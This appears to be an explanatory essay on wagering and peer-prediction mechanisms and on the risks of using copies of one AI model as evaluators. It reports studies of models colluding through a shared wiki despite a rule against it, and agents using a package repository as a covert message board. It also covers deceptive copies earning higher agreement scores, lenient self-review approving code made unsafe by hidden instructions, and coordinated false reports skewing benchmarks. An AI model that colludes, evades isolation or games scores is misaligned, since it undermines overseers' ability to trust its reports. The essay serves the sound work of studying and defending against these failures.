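In this version, honest reporting is still optimal and bettors have no reason to split into several identities. The budget no longer balances exactly, because the operator makes a profit whenever bettors disagree.

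The new rule also gives up normality. Chen, Devanur and colleagues give an example in which three bettors with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The bettor who believes 0.4 expects no gain, because the other two reports also average 0.4. If the first bettor switches from 0.1 to 0.4, that average rises to 0.55, and the middle bettor expects to gain 0.015. So a bettor can expect to gain more when a rival's report moves closer to the bettor's own belief. Under the weighted-score mechanism, the same change would lower the middle bettor's expected gain from 0.06 to 0.03.

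This conflict is hard to avoid. If payments change smoothly with the reports, nobody loses money when everyone agrees, and the mechanism is normal, then, provably, a bettor can always find a sure profit when the others disagree.

### Lotteries and private bets

Under both mechanisms, bettors usually risk only part of their stakes. Carol can lose about a third of her dollar in the example, so she and Dan would both like to bet more on the side. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) cites an earlier proof that no mechanism without randomness can rule out profitable side bets while also making honesty optimal and participation worthwhile and never needing a subsidy. *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock) studies a betting pool where a proxy bets optimally for each participant. The pool leaves no profitable side bets, but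 honesty is no longer optimal.

Chen, Liu and Wang get around the impossibility by holding a lottery. Each bettor receives tickets in proportion to what the weighted-score mechanism would have paid, and one ticket wins all the stakes. In the example, if the event happens, Carol has a 22% chance of winning the pot of 3, Dan 42% and Erin 35%. The idea comes from research on contests with a single prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) designs such contests to reward honest forecasts.

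Once the stakes are fixed, the lottery also makes honesty optimal for risk-averse bettors with no outside stake, just as payment in lottery tickets does for a single forecaster, but these bettors may not want to enter. The lottery also means that Erin's profit is no longer certain, since she can now lose her dollar. She still gains 0.06 on average in either outcome, so she can expect to come out ahead if she plays often enough.

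*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) considers employees who are afraid to bet against their own team. If all profits add up to zero, all but one of the bettors can add up their own profits and work out what the last one gained or lost. A mechanism therefore can't balance its budget exactly and also keep reports private, unless profits are almost entirely random.

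Their mechanism compares each bettor's score with a randomised version of the average, so the budget balances only on average. More privacy means smaller payments. At one setting they consider reasonable, changing one person's report can change the probability of any given profit for someone else by a factor of at most about 2.7. Expected profits at that setting are 63% of what they would be without privacy. The table is based on Chen, Liu and Wang's comparison.

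| Mechanism | Budget | Honesty is optimal | No profitable side bets | No single-bettor arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | Balances exactly | Yes | No | No |
| No arbitrage | Operator may profit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parimutuel consensus | Balances exactly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private | Balances on average | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lottery | Balances exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Wagers that reflect an expected advantage

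These mechanisms take the size of each stake as given. A risk-neutral bettor who could choose it would stake as much as possible on any expected gain, however small, so the stakes would make poor weights. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, address this problem for groups of language models owned by different companies. A model that wagers w and scores s receives

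w × (s − b − cw).

The baseline b depends only on the other bettors' reports and wagers. The constant c sets a charge, cw², that rises with the square of the wager.

Once w is fixed, the bettor's report affects only s, so honesty is optimal. The others' wagers no longer change the weight on the bettor's score, so this holds even for bettors who learn from one another. If A is the amount by which a bettor expects to beat the baseline, the expected payout is wA − cw². This is highest at

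w = A/(2c),

or at zero if A is negative. A bettor who expects twice the advantage therefore wagers twice as much.

The two variants differ in the baseline. The first uses the average of the others' scores, weighted by their wagers, as in the weighted-score mechanism. The second uses the score of the others' weighted average report, as in the no-arbitrage mechanism. Suppose c is 0.5, and Carol and Dan have wagered equal amounts on reports of 0.2 and 0.8. If Erin believes 0.9, she expects an advantage of 0.25 under the first variant and 0.16 under the second, and wagers those amounts. If she believes 0.5, she wagers 0.09 for a small sure profit under the first variant and nothing under the second. The first variant is normal but allows single-bettor arbitrage, while the second prevents such arbitrage but is not normal.

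The wager measures only the advantage a bettor *expects*. Under the second variant, a bettor with an immutable belief p, facing an average report q, wagers (p − q)²/(2c), so the bettor who disagrees most with the others wagers most, whether or not they know anything. A bettor has to recognise that others know more in order to wager nothing. For example, a model that has seen no evidence and reports 0.5 expects to score 0.75. If it knows that its rival has seen the evidence and will correctly report either 0.1 or 0.9, it expects the rival to score 0.91, so it wagers nothing.

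The operator may have to pay a subsidy. Suppose Carol wagers 0.1 and Dan 0.5, with c still at 0.5. If the event happens, Dan receives 0.175 but Carol loses only 0.065, so the operator pays 0.11. If it doesn't happen, the operator keeps 0.37. With the Brier score, the operator can never lose more than 1/(4c) on a question, or 0.5 here, no matter how many bettors take part or how much they wager. A higher c lowers this limit but shrinks the wagers. Because of the charge, a bettor can lose more than the amount wagered. A bettor who wagers 1 on a completely wrong report loses 1.5 if the others are completely right.

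### Experiments with language models

Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four small open-weight models, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' answers unchanged and trained a small separate network for each model to set its wagers, using only that model's internal state and payouts. They then averaged the models' answers, weighted by wager. The table compares the accuracy of this average, under the first variant, with that of an unweighted average and of a centrally trained method that uses every model's internal state.

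| Bettors and questions | Unweighted average | Wagers as weights | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model, one given the relevant research abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Four different models, medical exam questions | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Four different models, general knowledge | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
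| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

The model in the first row was right 88% of the time with the abstract and 63% without it. The copies learned to wager heavily when they had the abstract and close to nothing when they didn't. With eight copies, the accuracy of the unweighted average fell to 67%, while that of the wager-weighted average stayed at 87%. On the medical exam questions, the weighted average was more accurate than the best single model (79.8%), but on general knowledge it was slightly less accurate than the best single model (87.2%).

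Another test shows why the operator shouldn't weight models by their confidence. Evidence often revealed that an outcome was less certain than it had seemed, so the informed copy of the model was less confident than the others. Luo and colleagues measured how far each combined forecast was from the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. With four copies, the distance was 0.44 with weighting by confidence, 0.33 with an unweighted average and 0.09 with wagers. With twelve copies, the distance with wagers rose to 0.24, compared with 0.08 for central training. The informed copy always made the largest wager, but the combined weight of the eleven uninformed copies' small wagers probably made the forecast less accurate.

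The training method also leads models to wager too much. Each network learns to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is never negative. Suppose a model is equally likely to beat the baseline by 0.4 or fall short by 0.4. With c at 0.5, the best wagers in hindsight are 0.4 and 0, so the network learns to wager 0.2. But the expected advantage is zero, so the model should wager nothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages models to keep participating.

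On the general-knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, although two of the losses were within the margin of error. A company whose model lost money would have a reason to withdraw it or retrain it to wager differently. The experiments didn't test whether models report honestly, because no model was trained to give the answers that earn the highest payouts.

### Hedgers and other interested bettors

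The proofs that honesty is optimal in the weighted-score, no-arbitrage and Luo mechanisms assume risk-neutral bettors with no outside stake that depends on the forecast. Lambert and colleagues argue that risk neutrality is reasonable when people bet small amounts, and cite research on racetrack betting. But people can still hedge with a small bet. The homeowner in the earlier example would lose half her wealth in a flood. She believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 but reports 0.46. She would also report 0.46 in a small weighted-score bet with a fixed stake, though her report would be weighted only by that stake.

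Luo and colleagues' mechanism can give her much more weight, because she also chooses her wager as if she believed 0.46. Suppose ten risk-neutral bettors all believe 0.3, c is 0.5 and the operator uses the second variant. Without the homeowner, nobody expects an advantage, so nobody has a reason to wager. She wagers 0.026 because she wants the insurance, and each of the others then wagers about 0.004 because they expect to beat an average that includes her report. The operator gives her 38% of the weight, compared with 9% in an unweighted average, as if she had wagered more because she knew more, and the forecast rises to 0.36.

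Someone who gains from a higher forecast can buy weight in the same way, even if they are risk-neutral. Suppose bettors who report 0.3 have wagered a total of 1. A construction company also believes 0.3, but it gains 1 for each unit rise in the combined forecast. Under the second variant, it does best by wagering about 0.14 on a report of 0.74. The wager costs the company 0.038 on average, but it raises the forecast by 5.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.055 to the company.

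### Coalitions and false identities

Under the weighted-score mechanism, a group whose members share one belief also does best by reporting honestly, as long as someone outside the group has staked money. Lambert and colleagues say this of groups in general, but Chun and Shachter showed that members who disagree can use coalition arbitrage. In the earlier example, if Carol and Dan bet honestly against Erin, they lose a total of 0.06 whatever the outcome. If they both report 0.5, nobody gains or loses anything, so they are 0.06 better off at Erin's expense.

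Bettors can still gain by coordinating their reports when a mechanism rules out single-bettor arbitrage. Under the no-arbitrage mechanism, Carol and Dan lose a total of 0.09 if they report honestly, and they can again avoid the whole loss by both reporting 0.5, though this time the money comes from the operator's profit. A coalition of all the bettors can keep the operator's entire profit by agreeing on one report, whereas it can't gain under the weighted-score mechanism because the bettors' profits there always add up to zero.

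Luo and colleagues' mechanism is also vulnerable to bettors who split their wagers across several accounts, and the paper doesn't claim to protect against this. Because the charge is quadratic, ten small wagers incur a lower total charge than one large wager of the same total. Suppose Carol and Dan each wager 1 under the first variant, and Erin believes the probability is 0.9. With one account, she wagers 0.25, expects to gain 0.031 and has 11% of the weight. With ten, she does best by wagering about 0.11 from each, which raises her expected gain to 0.123 and her share of the weight to 36%. She still reports her belief honestly, but the operator gives it far too much weight.

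A person with three accounts can even profit without knowing anything. On a question that nobody else answers, one account reports 0 and another reports 1, both with negligible wagers, so their average score is 0.5 whatever the outcome. The third account reports 0.5, scores 0.75 and wagers 0.25. Under the first variant, the person makes a sure profit of about 0.03, which the operator pays. The second variant blocks this scheme because the third account has to beat the score that the average of the other two reports would get. That average is also 0.5, so the two scores are equal.

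## Copies of one AI model as evaluators

A developer who runs ten copies of one model as evaluators gets ten reports, but may have little more than one participant with ten accounts. The copies have the same weights and differ only in what the developer shows them and in the random sampling that produces their answers.

Copies of one AI model can give similar reports for several reasons. They have *shared errors* when they all accept the same flawed argument and each reports what it believes. They have a *shared bias or interest* when something other than correctness shifts all their reports in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers or for the model they are judging. Their reports are *coordinated* when a copy chooses its report because of what it sees or expects the others to do. If copies that can't observe one another make the same mistakes, that shows only correlation.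 To show coordination, an experimenter has to change what a copy sees of the others and find that the copy then behaves differently.

### Scores against the truth

Suppose the developer knows the right answers and scores each copy separately with the Brier score. Reporters who disagree can coordinate their reports for a sure joint gain, called coalition arbitrage. Copies with the same information hardly disagree, so they have little to gain this way. If random sampling gives their probabilities a standard deviation of 0.05, they would gain only 0.0025 each by all reporting the average.

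Copies with different evidence can disagree more. One might read the first half of a proof and put the chance that the proof is correct at 0.9, while another reads the second half, finds a doubtful step and says 0.3. If both reported 0.6 instead, they would gain 0.09 each. But because they reason alike, they could expect to gain more by telling each other what they had read, and both might then honestly report about 0.3. The developer would get a better forecast, but only one opinion instead of two.

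Scoring against the truth doesn't remove shared errors. If all ten copies give a false lemma a probability of 0.9, their average is also 0.9. But the error lowers every copy's score, so training can reduce it. When the developer scores copies on agreement, the same error raises their scores.

### Scores for agreement

Developers often want evaluations of work whose correctness they can't check. When nobody observes the outcome, *peer prediction* scores a report by how it relates to other reporters' reports. In the simplest version, two evaluators each say whether an answer is correct, and each scores 1 if they agree.

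Suppose half the answers are correct, two evaluators are each right 80% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, they are both right on 64% of the answers and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If both always say "correct", they agree on every answer.

The usual correction subtracts chance agreement. The developer can estimate this by comparing one evaluator's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different answer. Honest evaluators agree on half of these mismatched pairs, which leaves 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Evaluators that always return "correct" agree on all of them, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0.

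But the evaluators could also both say "correct" whenever an answer is longer than average. They would then always agree when judging the same answer but only half the time when judging different ones, so they would earn 0.5 even if length has nothing to do with correctness.

| How both evaluators judge | Agreement | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, right 80% of the time, independent errors | 68% | 0.18 |
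| Always "correct" | 100% | 0 |
| By a shared irrelevant feature | 100% | 0.50 |
| Honestly, right 80% of the time, error correlation 0.7 | 90% | 0.40 |
| Honestly, right 60% of the time, error correlation 0.7 | 86% | 0.36 |

The last two rows show that honest copies can benefit from shared errors without trying to. Two copies that are right 60% of the time, but make mostly the same mistakes, earn twice as much as two independent evaluators that are right 80% of the time. A developer who used this score to choose evaluators would choose the less accurate pair.

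Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, use a score of this kind to decide which web pages an AI-written summary should draw on. If a share π of the claims is true, the expected score for a pair of sources that take a position on every claim is

2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂.

Here η is the chance that a source supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. In the example, π is 0.5 and each η is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which again gives 0.18. Honest reporting gives a source the highest η its information allows, and so maximizes its expected score. The proof assumes that the sources' reports are independent once the truth of a claim is fixed. This assumption is more plausible for web pages by different authors than for copies of one model.

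Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the difficulty extends beyond this formula. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and every student can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance. They prove that if a payment rule uses only the reports and doesn't depend on prior knowledge of how the evaluators' information is related, it can't guarantee that honest grading is the best equilibrium for everyone.

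This is because the rule scores reports without any information about which feature they describe. Suppose it gives higher scores to the pattern of reports that careful reading produces than to the pattern that judging by length produces. In another class, the patterns could be reversed, and the rule would then give higher scores for judging by length. If careful reading takes effort, there is always some setting in which every student would be better off if they all used the irrelevant feature.

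### How many answers to check

A developer who can check some of the answers can make honesty pay again. Suppose it checks a random share c of them and scores each evaluator on these by its agreement with the truth, minus chance. An honest evaluator earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked answer, and one that judges by length earns 0. On unchecked answers, the developer still uses agreement between evaluators. If both evaluators use the same strategy, honesty pays at least as much as length when

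0.3c + 0.18(1 − c) ≥ 0.5(1 − c),

which requires c to be at least 0.32/0.62, or about 52%. If checked answers count tenfold, the 0.3 becomes 3 and the required share falls to about 10%.

These shares make two honest evaluators better off than two that judge by length. But an evaluator that switches to honest judging while its partner still judges by length earns nothing on unchecked answers, so it gains by switching only if 0.3c is more than 0.5(1 − c). That requires checks on more than 62.5% of the answers, or about 14% if checks count tenfold.

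Gao and colleagues compare this combination with a simpler rule, which gives a fixed reward for every unchecked answer. Under the simpler rule, if effort carries no penalty, checking any share of the answers above zero makes honesty strictly better, whatever the other evaluators do. Suppose judging honestly lowers an evaluator's reward by 0.03 per answer, perhaps because the developer penalizes long reasoning. At equal weight, the developer has to check 10% of the answers under the simpler rule and 56% if it also rewards agreement.

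They prove that, under conditions they consider natural, the same ordering holds for all the peer-prediction rules of this type that they knew of. The simpler rule never needs more checks than peer prediction. It also makes honesty the best strategy regardless of what others do, whereas peer prediction makes honesty only the most rewarding of several equilibria. Paying for agreement adds an incentive to follow the group, which the checks must overcome if the group is judging by length.

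The calculation assumes that evaluators can't tell which answers the developer will check. If they could, they might judge those answers honestly and the rest by length. The calculation also assumes that length is useless as evidence. If length gave the right verdict 60% of the time, evaluators who used it would earn 0.1 on each checked answer, and at equal weight the developer would have to check 62% of the answers.

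### Credit for one copy or for the group

In reinforcement learning, the developer updates one set of weights, so all the copies change together. But the developer still has to decide whether to reward each copy's report by that copy's own score or by the group's total.

When copies are scored against the truth with the Brier score, rewarding each copy for its own score favours the same report as rewarding it for the group's total, because a copy can't affect the others' scores. Rewarding the total only makes learning slower, because the other copies' scores add noise. If ten copies have independent scores, the total has ten times the variance of one score.

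It matters more if the developer scores the average of the reports and gives every copy that score. Suppose two copies each see a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 80% of the time. When the two pieces agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they conflict, the average should be 0.5. Training therefore pushes each copy to report 0.94 or 0.06, although its own evidence supports only 0.8 or 0.2. This improves the average, but a developer who reads one copy's report as its belief will think that copy is overconfident.

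Group credit can also strengthen the effect of a shared interest. In the earlier example, an evaluator exaggerated an answer's probability by 0.10 because it gained 0.2 if the developer selected that answer. Suppose the developer instead uses the average report of ten copies with the same interest. One copy moves the average by only a tenth of any change in its report, so if it is credited only with its own gain, it exaggerates by only 0.01. With group credit, the update counts the gain to all ten copies, and every copy exaggerates by 0.10. Even without group credit, the copies could exaggerate this much if each reasoned that the others would do whatever it did.

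If each copy earns its own score minus the average of the others' scores, the total is always zero, so group credit removes any incentive for accuracy.

With agreement scores, it makes little difference whether each copy is credited with its own score or the group's total, because two copies that agree receive the same score and the total is just twice that. The result depends on where training starts. Suppose each copy independently judges a fraction f of the answers by length and the rest honestly. Judging one more answer by length adds 0.5f to a copy's score on average, while judging it honestly adds 0.18(1 − f). Judging by length therefore scores higher once f exceeds 0.26, and training then pushes the copies to do it more. If the developer checks 10% of the answers at equal weight, this threshold rises to 0.31. If those checks count tenfold, it rises to about 0.75.

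### What happens in training on majority votes

Researchers already train models by sampling several answers to a problem and rewarding those that match the most common one. The model generates each answer without access to the others, and each answer receives its own reward.

This can produce a model that gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on science questions. It calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other sampled answers were also 0. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares voting with training on the true answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement rose much faster under voting, but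 without a matching gain in accuracy.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why separate problems end up with a common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and three samples, and the model gives one of the answers with probability p. The average push towards that answer is then proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive if p is above 0.5 and negative if it is below, so training reinforces whichever answer the model already gives more often. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, training makes the wrong answer more likely.

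That explanation treats each problem separately, but the problems share parameters. A parameter that affects only one problem gets that problem's share of the training signal, while a parameter that moves all the answers the same way, such as toward a particular number, gets the signal from every problem. While the model is unsure, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, even a small shared preference grows. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the shared preference has more time to dominate. Ding cites research by He and colleagues in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed with 512 or more. In Ding's experiments on a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

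These failures don't require coordination, since the reward made the answers alike even though no sample could observe another. However, voting often improves reasoning early in training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when votes can replace verification and whether their errors have a common component across a batch of problems. Errors can partly cancel in an update if they point in different directions, but not if they come from a common preference.

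*Co-RL* (2026) proves that training a model on its own majority vote strengthens whichever answer it already gives most often. If the labels come from a different model, which answer training strengthens depends on what that other model gives most often, so a model that is usually wrong about a problem can be corrected by one that is usually right. Two models that tend to give the same wrong answer would still reinforce it.

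### How much several evaluators are worth

Correlated errors limit what a developer gains from more copies. If N evaluators have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation ρ, their average error is as variable as that of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.7 even a thousand evaluators are worth no more than 1.43.

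In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how correlated the errors were among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The copies took turns trading in a market that used a logarithmic market scoring rule, on questions that offered one true answer and one common misconception. The average error correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies.

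The copies could see the price, so some of the correlation might have come from their following one another. But Begin and colleagues also ran copies of four models separately and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. This suggests that nearly all of the similarity comes from the models themselves, through shared errors rather than coordination. Preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers rated as better, increased the correlation. In one family of models, it rose at that stage from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. Some of the correlation also arises because certain questions are hard for everyone.

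Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate out the effect of item difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 people. After allowing for item difficulty, a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, but the actual panel was right 72% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these items may contain ambiguous sentences that models read differently from people, but a developer who wants to know what people think would still get the wrong result.

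In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models from different companies the same search results and asked them how 1,189 Kalshi markets had turned out. The models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

| Evaluators | Error correlation | Equivalent independent evaluators | Combined accuracy | Single-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
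| Begin: ten copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Kohli: nine models, main dataset | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% (best) |
| Kohli: nine models, second dataset | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% (best) |
| Kohli: nine models, choice of explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% (best) |
| Kota: three models, same evidence | 0.53–0.69 | 1.3–1.5 | 83.4% | 82.4% (best) |

When Kota let the three models read and respond to one another's reasoning, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident but wrong models persuading models that had been right. The models influenced one another's reports, but there is no sign that they were pursuing a joint aim.

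### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a more elaborate form of peer prediction to train and evaluate models. A small model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant, the *source*, earns

log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

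A source therefore earns more if its answer makes the other source's answer easier to predict. The idea is that someone who has solved a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

For training, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and instructed one to deceive. An expert with about one sixtieth as many parameters scored the copies' answers to questions from 85 subjects. The researchers then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to answer deceptively and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy that the model had lost, and worked better than asking a judge fifty times the expert's size to rate the answers directly.

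They prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof treats each participant's own answer as its only private information, the assumption that Gao and colleagues showed to be crucial. In the earlier example with two evaluators, an expert who knew how their reports were related would give honest evaluators an average score of 0.07, using natural logarithms. Evaluators who judged by length would get 0.69, because each one's report would reveal the other's exactly.

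The training experiment also began with three honest copies out of four, and Qiu and colleagues varied that number in an appendix. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when they made up half or more of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A single copy that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score with this smaller expert, whatever the others did. These results are reassuring about a lone deceiver, but less so about copies that a training update changes all at once.

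The researchers gave the deceptive copies the same instruction, and the copies didn't plan anything together. Their lies were similar, so each lie helped the expert predict the others. The result shows that this score can reward correlated deception, but not that models will coordinate to exploit it. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion.

The method's reliability also varied by subject. In mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across models and topics. In general knowledge, the correlation was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

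### Copies that find one another

People who can't communicate can still coordinate if one choice stands out to all of them. Two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main railway station at noon. This is called a *focal point*, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling. Copies of one model should be good at coordinating this way, since what stands out to one is likely to stand out to the others.

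Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested this with a quiz. Each copy had the answers to two of four questions in its private notes. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could have learned them in training. All the copies could write on a shared wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's note only by guessing the exact page title. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and didn't mention that the other participants were copies.

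The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer read it on a page where another copy had posted it and then gave it correctly. Averaged over five models, this happened on 17% of possible occasions with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models. Most of that difference came from how often copies that had an answer posted it.

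Similar habits alone can explain much of this. Tan and colleagues measured how pairs of copies behaved and calculated what larger groups would do if each copy acted independently. The calculation was accurate to within about 2 percentage points for groups of up to 16. However, the copies in that study also broke the rule against passing one another information, which goes beyond making the same mistakes.

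In larger groups, some copies also responded to what others had done. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, one of the models, posted more often after reading a page with many notes on it. To test whether the page was the cause, the researchers showed copies playing in pairs a page from a game with 64 copies. The share that posted their answers rose from 20% to 63%. This is the clearest evidence of coordination in the experiments here, because changing what copies saw of the others changed what they did.

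In groups of 16, the rule against sharing reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55% of the time without the rule and never when the prompt included it. Copies of Gemma 3 27B colluded 73% of the time despite the rule. More capable models didn't collude more.

The experiment shows that separate copies can find a common channel without a plan. It doesn't show that evaluators would agree on false reports, because the quiz copies had no verdicts to give and nobody trained them on the results. Tan and colleagues designed the experiment after two incidents in 2026. In one, OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another used a package repository as a message board while they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the other, agents that were only supposed to read the internet made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki, many to help one another with their tasks.

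### Leniency towards a model's own work

A shared interest is most likely to matter when copies of a model judge that model's output. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions. They kept the action the same and changed only whether it appeared as a user's submission for review or as the model's own work earlier in the conversation.

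The models were more lenient in the second version, especially towards work they had actually produced. In one test, models wrote code after reading comments that contained hidden instructions to make it unsafe. A reviewer was up to five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared as the reviewer's own. In another test, when a model rated code in the same response in which it wrote the code, the chance that working code got a higher rating than faulty code fell from 99% to 89%. The leniency raised the ratings of faulty code the most. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

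But telling a model that it had written something didn't make it more lenient. The effect was also much smaller, or absent, when another model or a person had written the work. This counts against the idea that models protect their copies out of loyalty, since a loyal model should be more lenient when told that it wrote the work. The leniency seems to depend on the model having already committed itself in the conversation. A fresh copy that reads the work as a user's submission avoids most of it.

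Khullar and colleagues distinguish this leniency from models' tendency, found in earlier research, to prefer their own text when choosing between several texts. One proposed explanation is that a model's own writing is more predictable to it, and a fresh copy could still have that preference. If ten copies all favour a familiar style, scoring them on agreement rewards that shared preference even though it is irrelevant. Both tendencies are shared biases, and neither requires one copy to consider what another will report.

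### What a bloc of false reports can do

Even a few coordinated reports can be powerful. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which many evaluators run the same benchmark and submit the scores they obtain. The system discards outliers, combines the rest and pays each evaluator more the closer its report is to the median.

They then simulated an attack on 100 scores for one model, whose combined score was 71.90. When they replaced 10 of the scores with the same inflated number, the combined score rose to 72.70, enough to move the model ahead of a rival on 72.46. When they replaced 50, the system kept all the false scores but only ten of the honest ones, so the false scores' share rose from 50% to 83%. Identical scores pull the median towards themselves and shrink the measured spread, so honest scores start to look like outliers. The stated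 margin of error also shrank as the result became less accurate.

The system requires evaluators to commit to their scores before they see anyone else's. This prevents copying, but it doesn't stop evaluators who have already agreed on a number, or one operator with many accounts. Yang and colleagues wrote the false reports themselves, so the simulation shows how much damage coordination could do, but not how likely it is. A shared bias could do similar damage if it led many copies of a model to give nearly the same wrong score.

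### Reducing the dependence

A developer can use models from different families as evaluators. In the experiments by Begin and colleagues, this reduced the error correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, so ten evaluators were worth about 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. At a correlation of 0.40, no number of evaluators is worth more than 2.5 independent ones. Weaker models can also lower the panel's accuracy by outvoting a better one. In two of Kohli's three datasets, the best judge alone beat all nine together. A developer that knows which judge is best may do better to use it alone and spend the rest of the budget on checks.

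Groups that mix model families also have more trouble coordinating. In the wiki game, copies of two different models rarely chose the same page titles, and every mixed group colluded less than the average of the corresponding single-model groups. With eight copies of each model, however, the shortfall was only 6 points, because each model's copies still coordinated with one another. Mixing also doesn't prevent coordination based on features that every model can detect. For example, models from different companies may all detect that one answer is longer.

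A developer can make agreement between copies more informative by giving each copy different sources, or by asking one to check a calculation and another to test the result by a different method. A misleading source then affects only one of them. The developer can also hide features that copies could use to agree. Suppose copies compare two answers and tend to favour the first. If the developer reverses the order for one copy in each pair, copies that always choose the first answer will disagree every time. If the developer randomizes the order separately for each copy, they will agree only half the time, which earns nothing after chance agreement is subtracted.

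Separation usually makes a copy less accurate, because it sees less evidence. Some features can't be hidden, because an evaluator has to read the answer to judge it. Simpler changes to the prompt may achieve part of the effect. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, their error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy.

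Of these measures, only checks against the truth can reveal an error that all the evaluators share, and only if the checker doesn't share it too. If the developer takes its answer key from a majority vote of the same model's copies, the key will contain the same mistakes.

The developer also has to choose which answers to check, and errors are more likely where evaluators disagree. All three of Kota's models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the rest, their combined answer was right only about 71% of the time, so scarce human judgement would be most useful there. But a developer who checked only disagreements would have missed the 29 items in Kohli's main dataset on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. Evaluators could also avoid scrutiny by agreeing if they earned a fixed reward for unchecked answers. The developer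 therefore has to check a random sample of the answers that every evaluator accepts.
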